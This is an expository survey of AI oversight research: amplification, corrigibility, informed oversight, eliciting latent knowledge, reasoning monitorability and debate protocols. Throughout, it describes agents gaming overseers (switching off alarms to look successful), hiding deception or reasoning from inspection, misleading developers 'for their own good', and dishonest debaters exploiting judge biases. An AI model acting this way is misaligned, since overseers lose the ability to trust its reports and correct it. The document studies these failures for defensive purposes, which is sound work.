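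An overseer who sees a task only in fragments loses abilities that depend on seeing the whole. A translator, for example, knows far more about a language than they can put into words, and can use that knowledge only when reading full sentences in context. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control, depends on the same kind of knowledge. A person trying to be corrigible forms a picture of the user, works out what the request means, and weighs it against the user's wider values. People can't fully explain how they do this, so they can't easily pass it on in fragments.

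Dai expected such an overseer to be too literal and often to miss ambiguity in a request. A city that asks which transit design "serves more people" may mean regular riders, while a worker counts everyone who lives near a stop. The system could try to make up for this later by learning from books or outsiders. But it would face the same choice again, because long exchanges could corrupt the outsiders and short ones would leave out what the system needs to know.

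Christiano took this seriously. His list of obstacles that might make the approach fail includes parts of human thinking that are too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split safely. He gave half the prize money to Dai's post and the discussion around it. One participant in that discussion described a trade-off in which overseers who see a lot may be capable but open to corruption, while overseers who see little may mean well but be incapable. The participant considered it an open question whether any amount in between is good enough on both counts.

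Another critic concluded that the method could be safe or match the best AI systems, but not both. Christiano answered that he aimed to match only certain techniques, mainly reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward), not systems that copy human expertise in large pieces. This narrows the problem, but a developer using the method would still have to give up any advantage of copying in large pieces.

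### Whether trying to help is enough

Christiano's main reply to Dai is that the small pieces only have to carry a core of reasoning, not everything a person knows. That core must never work against the user, and it must get better at understanding the user as amplification goes on. He was not optimistic about finding a core that understood the user well from the start.

In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano defines alignment by what the AI is trying to do, so he counts this as a mistake, one that a competent agent would probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it had covered its tracks because it knew that the user would otherwise stop it.

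The distinction matters because an agent that is still trying to help will accept correction. A copy of X that overestimates ridership by mistake will revise its forecast when it sees the passenger counts, but one that overestimates on purpose will try to explain them away. Christiano hopes that corrigible agents are in a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which an agent moves towards good outcomes even if it begins with many false beliefs. He plans to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, work out in what sense this creates such a basin, and make the agent competent enough to start inside it.

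This assumes that someone notices the mistakes in time to correct them. The bank's customers may never trace the theft, and a mistaken thirty-year forecast won't be corrected until the thirty years are up, after many later agents have learned it. Even if H and every copy mean well, they won't have a reason to recheck their estimates if they all trust margins of error that are too narrow.

An agent might at least ask before doing anything drastic, but one participant in the discussion doubted that it would know when to ask, since recognising a high-stakes decision may take understanding that the agent lacks. He compared this to a founder hiring a well-meaning chief executive who doesn't understand what makes the company work. Christiano replied that simple signs, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses a lot of resources, are enough to identify most of these decisions. He also thought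 that catastrophic honest mistakes would be quite rare, while the other participant expected them by default, and neither had measurements to settle the disagreement.

The idea of corrigibility is unclear. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argues that a strong version of it makes no sense without a full understanding of human values. In a comment on it, Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely and that he knew of no training method that would ensure it. Another critic suspected that the broad basin of corrigibility contains agents that seem corrigible only until they are strong enough to rebel.

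H can also introduce harmful aims through careless wording. Christiano advises against asking a copy "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" unless the copy also works out the drawbacks of each method. Similarly, H shouldn't ask which behaviour is best according to a given set of values, because a copy that takes the values as settled may treat the user's attempts to correct them as an obstacle. H would do better to ask what to do given that these values are only a best guess. H would have to be this careful at every step, which Christiano thought was doable, though he wasn't sure.

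### Good parts and a bad whole

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged the assumption that a system made of well-meaning parts will also be well-meaning. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives fluent replies. If someone uses the room to order a meal, the person inside can't express their own taste in food, because they don't know they are ordering. Yudkowsky argued that a worker who handles one fragment of a plan likewise can't apply their own good values to it.

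Yudkowsky's test case is a system of workers who each live for a day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Together they must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. If they succeed, something in the system understands calculus although no worker does, so no worker can judge whether the system is using it well. He would expect the system to manipulate the workers if it is trying to win their approval.

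Christiano agrees, in the discussion with Dai, that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. But he argues that bad aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, in which a process searches hard for results that score well by the wrong standard. He would therefore start with weak agents that don't search this way, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that kind of search, and repeat.

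Amplification can work only if difficult thinking splits into steps that people understand well enough to keep harmful searches out. Christiano said that this was probably where he and Yudkowsky disagreed, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. He also assumes that people who each have only a short time would together converge on good enough answers. If they wouldn't, amplification would be approximating a process that falls short.

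Yudkowsky saw more promise in imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person has only that person's properties, so it has no hidden aims of its own. But he thought that making an exact copy would take a system already more powerful than the person, and he asked how quickly the guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less exact. A copy that differs only in being slightly less clever would probably be safe, but one that merely looks right to a human inspector could have any fault the inspector can't detect. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while secretly using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. The program would pass every test of whether it solves the cube.

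Christiano replied that, instead of exact imitation, he relies on a smarter overseer being able to look into the agent's reasoning and on techniques that prevent rare but disastrous failures. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

### When copies have reasons not to answer

Another critic pointed out that even if the copies are exact and combining them preserves the person's aims, HCH might not answer the question, because it does what the person would do in its position. Somebody who knew that writing "42" would save the world, and that any other reply would doom it, would write "42" when asked for the capital of France. In a less contrived case, HCH decides that the developers have asked the wrong question and gives them an answer that it thinks will do a thousand times more good.

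The same problem could affect ordinary training data on a smaller scale. If H is convinced that the city should build homes near jobs before it builds any new lines, H may make both transit designs look worse than they are. Every copy of H has the same motive, so checking one copy against another won't reveal it. A person paid to estimate maintenance costs usually has little reason to distort the estimates, but the objection carries more weight when the answers could change something the person cares deeply about.

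A defender of the method replied that the first system only has to be a meek research assistant. During training, H could follow rules that require staying on task and refusing dangerous questions, and the agent would learn to do the same. The critic objected that this abandons the original argument for safety, which was that the agent imitates the person. Now the agent must imitate the person except where the person would depart from the task. A rule against off-task answers also doesn't change H's motives, so H may look for a permitted way to say the same thing. And if a new situation offers a stronger reason to break the rules than any in training, the training data don't determine what the agent will do.

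A system that misleads its developers for their own good can still be aligned by Christiano's definition. The critic concluded from this that developers who catch the system manipulating them can't assume from that alone that it is working against them.

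## Whether the overseer can find out what the agent knows

Developers can catch an agent working against them only if the overseer can tell which of the agent's actions do harm. Christiano calls this requirement informed oversight. The overseer must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Even an overseer cleverer than the agent can fail to do this. In Christiano's original example, an agent has to write something new but copies from an existing book. The overseer may have better literary judgement than the agent but can't search every book for the passage, and so gives the copied work a high score.

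Wei Dai asked for an example with higher stakes, and Christiano described an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer gives it a high score when no attack seems to have happened. Training then favours any action that makes the overseer believe there was no attack, so switching off the alarms works as well as keeping the attackers out. The overseer could watch every bit the agent sends and still miss what happened, because harmful traffic can look innocuous to someone who doesn't understand what it does.

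### Rejecting what the overseer cannot follow

Dai suggested giving a low score to any action whose purpose the overseer can't follow. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but the next round of amplification should raise that level. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought it plausible that intelligent human behaviour depends on them. By the time an amplified overseer can explain one such action, the agent may be capable enough to find others that nobody can explain. A developer who rejects all such actions ends up with a weaker system than a rival who trains on results. The rule is also hard to apply because every action has some consequences the overseer understands and many the overseer doesn't.

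If the overseer accepts an action because it has worked before, the original problem comes back, because switching off the alarms has also appeared to the overseer to work every time, and only the agent knows why the network looked safe. Dai then proposed that overseers ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. Christiano answered that people who work out a sophisticated plan usually understand why it should succeed, but someone given the plan by the agent may not.

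Dai pointed out that people don't always understand their own plans either. An administrator with a faulty attack detector might try many settings, find one that happens to mislead the detector, and then use it everywhere. Christiano had already conceded that learning from past success carries this risk, but he thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out.

### Asking the copies

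Iterated amplification seems to let the overseer find out what the agent knows, because the amplified overseer includes several copies of the agent. If the agent can predict that a message will switch off the alarms, a copy should be able to predict it too, and H only has to ask. Christiano wanted amplification to produce an overseer who knows every particular thing the agent knows.

That is a much stronger requirement than better average accuracy. Suppose the amplified overseer judges 95% of actions correctly, and the agent alone would judge 90% correctly. If the agent can recognise even a few of the actions that the overseer wrongly approves, training on the overseer's scores will make it more likely to take them.

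A copy may also be unable to tell H what it knows. Training adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and keeps the adjustments that lead to good actions. Like the translator, the agent may then be able to use what it has learned but not explain it. An agent trained on years of passenger records might use a faint pattern across thousands of them to forecast correctly that a new line will lose riders. If H asks a copy why, it can give only the reasons it can put into words, which may have little to do with the pattern.

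Dai guessed that the overseer is at a disadvantage because the agent has absorbed every past example, while the overseer judges each new action from the same fixed starting point. Dai suggested that perhaps the overseer should have the training data too. Christiano agreed that this helps and took it as a reason to think the problem might be solvable. But he thought an overseer who reasons explicitly about the data is not guaranteed to learn everything from it that the agent did.

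Dai also asked whether the agent could submit an explanation with each action. Christiano had two doubts. First, an overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and the agent that proposed the action has no incentive to give one. Debate, where a second agent argues the other side, is one response to this problem. Second, no hint can convey a complicated regularity that the agent can't state.

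An overseer this well informed needs a lot of computation. If judging an action takes ten times as much computation as choosing it, scoring every action makes training take eleven times as much. Scoring one action in ten only doubles the total, and scoring one in a hundred adds 10%. Christiano therefore considered the extra computation acceptable if the agent can learn from few enough scores. Dai was not sure that an agent trained this way would keep up with one trained on a simple reward that takes little computation.

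### Whether imitation avoids the problem

All of this concerns an agent that looks for actions the overseer will score highly. Dai asked whether the problem would remain if the agent only imitated the overseer. Christiano answered that imitation removes the need for informed oversight in setting the target, because the agent copies whatever the amplified overseer does and has no score to exploit. But he said developers would still need informed oversight to check the trained agent, since matching the overseer during training doesn't show how it will act on unfamiliar inputs.

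Another participant argued that even the behavior the agent is trained to imitate could include bad actions. If the amplified overseer searches through a huge number of plans, it may choose one that only looks good. The agent then learns to produce that plan without repeating the search. To do this, it must have learned some facts that distinguish that plan from the others, and an overseer who could extract those facts might see what was wrong with the plan.

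Dai wondered why anyone would use scores in that case. Developers usually use them because they have nobody to demonstrate the task, scoring takes less effort than demonstrating, or they want the agent to exceed the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply, since the amplified overseer can already demonstrate at the level the agent is supposed to reach. Christiano answered that developers who rely on imitation alone will fall behind those who use reinforcement learning, unless reinforcement learning adds nothing. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. How much of the problem a developer can avoid therefore depends on how much ability the agent loses by relying on imitation, which neither side had measured.

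### What it would mean to know at least as much

In 2019 Christiano tried to define the property that the overseer needs. He called it ascription universality, an awkward name he chose partly to show that the definition was preliminary. Informally, it means that the overseer's beliefs are at least as good as any that one could reasonably attribute to the agent.

*Towards formalizing universality* begins by defining what it means to have a belief. The overseer's beliefs are simply the answers it gives when asked. An agent may not answer honestly, or at all, so the definition allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour or its internal workings. For example, if a program outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, one can say that the program knows that 113,327 is prime. An attribution is unreasonable if the hard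 part of finding the answer is done in making the attribution rather than by the program. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know Fermat's Last Theorem, although it gives the right answer when asked whether the theorem is true.

The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. Christiano couldn't require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction. He instead defined "better informed" from the viewpoint of an observer, such as the developer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the agent's. The overseer dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity Z and every simply defined piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

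E[Z | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[Z] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Suppose the observer learns that the overseer puts the chance that the alarms are disabled at 2% and the agent puts it at 90%. If the overseer dominates, the observer's estimate becomes 2%. If hearing the agent's figure would make the observer start to worry, the observer thinks the agent may know something the overseer doesn't, so the overseer does not dominate.

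No single overseer can dominate every possible program, because some program will always have more sophisticated beliefs. The definition therefore matches each program with an overseer, ideally one that is only slightly more powerful than the program. A family of overseers is ascription universal if each program's overseer dominates all the beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to that program. In the idealised version, the overseer depends only on the program's complexity, while in the practical version it can also use the program itself as a hint, for example by inspecting a neural network's internal workings during training.

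If an overseer has this property, informed oversight follows from a short argument. The overseer scores each action by the value it expects the action to have, and the agent picks the action with the highest score. The observer trusts the overseer's expectations whatever the agent believes, so the observer must also expect that action to be the best. The argument assumes that the agent keeps choosing the highest-scoring action in new situations.

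The definition depends heavily on who the observer is. If the observer knows some chemistry, the overseer must know it too. The impoverished overseer, who sees only short messages, therefore fails to meet the definition when the observer is an ordinary person. It might be met if the observer knew as little as the overseer, but Dai saw no reason to trust such an observer's viewpoint. Christiano took the difficulty as a sign that the definition needed improving.

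Shared mistakes are more serious for a fallible overseer. Suppose that H, the overseer and the developer all trust forecasts with narrow margins of error. An agent that has learned from data to distrust such forecasts knows better, but the developer would side with the overseer, and the overseer would still count as dominant. Christiano considered agents that exploit a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as excessive optimism about some kind of activity. He replied that a universal overseer would know about the flaw, and that by continuing to reason that way it would in some sense endorse the result. But a result the overseer endorses can still be wrong, as can an argument that survives every review.

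### Programs that work for reasons nobody has

*Towards formalizing universality* also discusses which programs would be hardest to dominate. Christiano considers programs found by searching for whatever predicts past data well. If the program makes deductions from rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the overseer can check that the rules would have predicted the data, conclude that they are probably true, and make the same deductions.

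A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. It may contain all the information about whether the people in the room are happy, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer has to find a rule that translates atoms into people and moods. Christiano hoped that finding the rule would take little more work than finding the simulation.

His hardest example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table with numbers that satisfy certain constraints and maximise a formula, then reads its forecast from one cell. The other cells may correspond to facts about the world, but the overseer isn't told which facts. The overseer can easily learn to trust the forecast by checking the program's record, but learning what the rest of the table means, and whether to believe it, is much harder. Christiano hoped that a careful reasoner would look for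 the interpretation that best explains both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed. He called this discussion speculative, and remained much more worried about opaque programs that "just work" than about agents that design other agents. He also thought that none of the practical overseers he listed, including HCH with tools for inspecting a network, would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms.

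### Earlier models that inspect later ones

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes how developers could inspect the agent during training. The agent still learns to imitate the amplified overseer, but each time the developers update the model that supplies the targets, a person helped by an earlier version checks the new agent for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. The person uses transparency tools, which analyse a network's internal workings, and inputs designed to provoke failures. If they find a problem, the developers can fix it or try another approach before deploying the model.

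Inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive agent may start hiding the evidence. The overseer also has to be strong enough to detect deception. Under this schedule, it is always at least as strong as the models that supplied the training targets, but the agent can surpass those targets if it finds a more compact way to do the same work. Hubinger adds that the method needs this kind of compression to be practical. Even an overseer stronger than the agent could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it, which depends largely on the transparency tools. And if training doesn't naturally produce transparent agents, they may never pass inspection.

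The overseer could check for a simpler property that rules out deception, rather than look for deception directly. Hubinger suggests myopia, which here means that the agent chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, and not by what the output will cause. A myopic agent would therefore have no reason to deceive anyone.

Dai raised a case in which inspecting the agent's thoughts would reveal no plot. During training, the agent might have a thought about some unrelated subject that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and so earns a very high score. Training would then reinforce that thought, even though the agent isn't trying to attack the overseer.

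Hubinger also proposed inspecting the training history. Suppose an attack takes at least 100 training steps to develop. If, before those steps are up, an amplified earlier model reviews the versions since the last check, it can find the attack while it is still developing, and the developers can retrain from just before it began. The reviewer does not have to examine all 100 versions. It can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes about seven inspections to find the last version it can still oversee. The history also matters because an agent could work out during training when to betray its developers and then keep only the resulting instructions, leaving no reasoning in the finished agent to discover.

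This reply assumes that training changes the agent slowly and smoothly, so that some earlier version, once amplified, can always oversee the current one. Hubinger thought it would be fairly surprising if future methods broke this assumption. Dai was less sure, because people sometimes improve suddenly, and a training method could learn to predict where a process is heading and jump there. The reply also assumes that no easily found strategy would firmly convince the overseer that a bad agent is acceptable. Doubt alone is harmless, because the developers can retrain any agent the overseer is unsure about. Dai asked what looking for attacks would involve and how anyone could know that the search catches all of them. Hubinger said that this was the hard part and still a very open question.

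### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies what happens when developers train a model to report what it knows. Its main example is an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of the sequences that look good replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

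The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases, where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will be just as honest in complicated ones. A "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data can't distinguish them. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

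Predictable human mistakes make the human simulator fit the training labels better than the direct translator does. Suppose people label 10,000 training cases and are predictably wrong about 100 of them. The direct translator disagrees with 100 labels and the human simulator with none. Random mislabelling doesn't give the simulator this advantage, because neither reporter can predict which labels will be wrong. Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside, because the problem remains even if every label is correct.

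This showed that H may not be able to rely on simply asking the copies. They learn from the amplified overseer's answers, so training rewards them for saying what the overseer would conclude. A copy that predicts the overseer's conclusion gives the same answers as one that says what it knows when the overseer is right, and it fits the training data better when the overseer is wrong. If H asks a copy whether the alarms are still on, the answer may therefore be only what H would have believed anyway.

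More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI learns to fool them. They also considered richer training data and ways of favouring the direct translator during training, but described a case where each could still fail. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that a dishonest reporter is possible, but not how likely one is. In December 2021 they saw many unexplored approaches and hoped for significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear account of why the problem is hard.

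### Reading the reasoning that models write down

By 2025 many language models wrote out a chain of reasoning before they answered. An overseer can read this text, which the 2018 design did not provide. If an agent writes that it will switch off the alarms so that nobody notices the attack, H can reject the action without understanding the network traffic. H can also ask a copy whether anything in the text looks suspicious.

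However, the text may leave out some of what influenced the action. It won't include patterns the agent can't put into words, and the agent may omit things it could have stated. Scoring the reasoning can make this worse, because if the overseer marks down suspicious passages, training favours agents that don't write them, even if they still do what the passages described.

How much an overseer can learn this way may also vary between models. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. An overseer who reads a plan to disable the alarms still has good grounds for rejecting the action. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence that the action is safe, and that evidence weakens further as monitorability falls.

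## Formal results on debate when some human answers are wrong

If an overseer can't tell from an agent's written reasoning whether its answer is sound, they can have another model attack the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. One model defends an answer, another looks for the part most likely to be wrong, and the person judges only that part. Beth Barnes, who ran early trials of debate with people, contrasted it with amplification on the podcast AXRP (2021). She said that in debate two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's, whereas in amplification models take on sub-tasks.

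### Judging one node instead of forty

Take the tree of 40 questions again, with one question at the top, three below it, then nine, then 27. To check the whole answer, H would have to judge all 40 nodes, asking of each whether it is true or follows from the answers beneath it. A debate about the same tree could go like this:

1. The defender says that the first transit design is better, because it costs less in total, is more useful to the city and carries no serious risk.
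2. The critic picks the claim about total cost.
3. The defender supports it with figures for construction, maintenance and financing, and the critic picks maintenance.
4. The defender splits maintenance into track, trains and stations, and the critic picks the track.
5. H judges whether the figure for track is right. If it is, the defender wins.

At any level, the critic can instead object that the sub-answers don't support the answer above them, and H then judges that step. Either way, H makes one judgement rather than 40. In a tree of 121 questions, the critic makes one more choice, but H still makes only one judgement. H accepts the other answers without checking them, assuming that a capable critic would have attacked any that were wrong.

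If H errs at random on 1% of judgements, the chance of at least one error falls from 33% for the whole tree to 1% for the debate, but an error in the debate decides the result.

Systematic mistakes do much more damage, because the models choose which question H judges. Suppose H always rejects a correct figure for track maintenance but judges the other 26 bottom questions correctly. A random spot check would hit this mistake one time in 27, but a dishonest critic that has learned about it can steer every debate to that figure and beat a correct answer every time. A dishonest defender can exploit the opposite mistake by building its argument so that the false step is one H would accept.

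### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when H judges perfectly. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials in which people played both debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano had already fixed several ways of cheating. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules now allow cross-examination. The developers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. They also stopped rewarding debaters simply for winning. Under the old rule, a debater who claimed to be 99.99% certain would win 98 debates out of 100 against one who correctly said 98%.

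They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but neither knows which.

In the simplest example, which comes from logic, the defender has to argue for a false claim F. It picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together these prove F. Exactly one of them is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The defender can split each claim in a similar way, using new statements with even chances, and exactly one of the four new claims is false. After ten levels the argument has 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.

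The critic has to guess which half contains the flaw ten times in a row, so it finds the false claim in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, H correctly judges a true claim to be true, and the defender wins. To have a 90% chance of finding the false claim by checking claims at random, H would have to check 922 of the 1,024.

To H, an honest argument with 1,024 true claims would look almost identical to the false one. An honest critic of the false argument can say only that one of its claims must be wrong, without saying which, and a dishonest critic can say the same about the honest argument. H's mistakes make the two arguments even harder to tell apart. Suppose H wrongly rejects the same ten true claims every time. If H checks every claim, H will reject ten in the honest argument and eleven in the false one, or ten in both if H accepts the false claim.

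A well-known example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and modern cryptography relies on this. The defender claims that the number has no factor below some value and none above it. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but can't efficiently work out which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in practice, because the critic might persuade H that finding factors is much harder than testing for them.

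Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments in ordinary language. The defender looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The sub-claim must also be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. If the defender repeats this many times, it ends up either defending something true or having many false claims it is allowed to assume. They could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

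The trick works only if the critic has no other way to convince H. The critic can easily be in that position when its knowledge comes from experience, like that of the agent trained on passenger records. It may be confident that a forecast is too high without knowing which of a thousand figures is wrong. A reader suggested that the critic could object that the argument as a whole looks suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the critic's reasons to be hard to defend, since an expert may only be able to say that this way of approaching the problem tends to get messy.

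Rejecting every long argument would stop the trick, but honest arguments are often long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and one had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The two sides' probabilities for the bottom claims were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, so H would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

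Amplification has an equivalent problem, even without a dishonest debater. According to Barnes, it arises when H splits a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. An amplified overseer that does this and gets a wrong answer can look just like one that splits the question well and gets the right answer, unless someone examines the whole tree of sub-questions.

The 2018 theory of debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest critic could always find the flaw. Under that assumption, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation could settle problems whose full solution is far too long to read. For ordinary debaters, Barnes and Christiano reached a much weaker conclusion, that H can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many flaws.

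### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build on the second kind of argument. They replace the critic with an estimator, which doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The defender becomes the prover, and the debate works as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives its own probability for the claim in question.
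2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims, which also determines the probability of each one alone.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that H can judge.

At the bottom of the debate, the prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses that amount if it didn't. Before that, it can earn smaller rewards by catching cases where the estimator's probabilities for the sub-claims don't fit the probability it gave for the claim above. In these rounds, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

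In the earlier argument with 1,024 claims, the estimator says that the conclusion is false and that the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the claims. When the debate reaches a single claim, the estimator therefore gives it a 1,023 in 1,024 probability of being true. If the prover says this is too low, it gains 1/1,024 when the claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 in the one case out of 1,024 where the claim is false. On average the prover gains nothing, whereas under the old rules the same argument won almost every debate.

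The new rules make the honest prover's task harder. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 true steps. A dishonest estimator can say that the conclusion is certainly false and give each step a 99% chance of being true, on the assumption that exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so although the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, the prover can only point to an error of one percentage point on any step.

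Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. Suppose each sub-answer has at most a probability p of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the answer that depends on them then has at most a probability ρp of being wrong, however the errors coincide. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. With 12 studies, eight are favourable, and the majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are flawed. If two of the eight, chosen at random, were always flawed, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being flawed and the majority would always disappear, so ρ is 4. For the conclusion that needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100.

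The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. Let d be the number of times the prover splits a claim on the way down. An honest prover that can answer all its sub-questions and has a ρ-stable argument earns, on average, at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever the estimator does. Against a prover that is right on only a share a of the questions, some estimator can hold the average reward to at most

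a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. This second result doesn't require stability. If a true argument is unstable, the prover may go unrewarded for it, but a false argument gains nothing from being unstable.

Suppose each claim has three sub-claims and the debate goes down three levels. If a claim holds whenever two of its three sub-claims do, ρ is 1.5 and the honest prover earns at least 0.20. A prover that is right 90% of the time earns at most about 0.18, plus the margin. If a claim holds only when all three sub-claims do, ρ is 3 and the two figures are 0.0123 and 0.0111. The gap between them is 16 times smaller, and since the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², telling the two provers apart takes up to 256 times as much computation. A developer who knows ρ and d also knows how much an honest prover should earn, so a lower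 average payoff would suggest that training has failed.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee is about average rewards, so it doesn't ensure that H reaches the right verdict in any particular debate. It also establishes only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to find one by training. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with small language models, which did not learn either role well, but Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. The number of sub-claims per split also has to stay small, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor that is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

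The estimator must also have roughly the same knowledge as the prover. When a reader asked what happens if only the prover can locate the flaw, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. This is the informed oversight problem again, with the estimator as the overseer.

It is unknown how many useful arguments are stable. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it. But somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person could do this reliably for even three pieces. *Prover-Estimator Debate* is a shorter account that uses an earlier definition of stability, and the revised paper of July 2026 corrects an error in the main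 theorem that came from that definition.

In a comment on that account, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. For her, the difficulty had been accepting good arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate does better than rejecting them all because it can reward long arguments that are stable, but it does little for arguments in which every step has to hold, such as mathematical proofs. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one, which would let H trust some of those arguments too. Irving agreed with her assessment.

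### When the person at the bottom is wrong

The theorem treats H's judgement of the final sub-claim as the truth. Charlie Steiner, another reader, asked what would happen if people always found positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. H might accept that nine trains in ten will run on time but reject that one in ten will be late, which is the same forecast. The prover writes the sub-claims and picks between them, so it can choose the wording that suits it. The prover can take advantage whether the estimator gives both claims the same probability, and so disagrees with H on one of them, or predicts H's verdicts, and so contradicts itself.

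Irving replied that we need to establish whether it would be safe to work through the whole tree, with H answering every question at the bottom, given the mistakes H makes. We also need to establish whether training by debate gives the same result with less work. Systematic bias can make working through the whole tree unsafe, and then even a perfect debate reaches the same wrong result, though with less work.

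Irving's post for UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, puts this formally. Irving writes the person, who may answer the same question differently each time, as

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. M is the procedure that would settle the main question if anyone could afford to run it in full, and it can learn about H only by asking questions. The claim that needs support is that M(H) is safe, meaning M run with this particular fallible person.

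M must therefore ask often enough to be robust to noise, and ask different questions to be robust to systematic error. If H always underestimates maintenance costs, for example, M might ask what similar cities have spent. Irving calls this a lot to ask of M. It is more realistic to start from a procedure that would be safe if H made only random errors, then add protection against a limited number of systematic ones.

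Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε (the tolerance) of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Irving also lets the critic choose a rule for rejecting answers and replace H's answer to any question the rule covers with any other answer. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. An honest critic would use it to remove H's mistakes, and a dishonest one to remove good answers.

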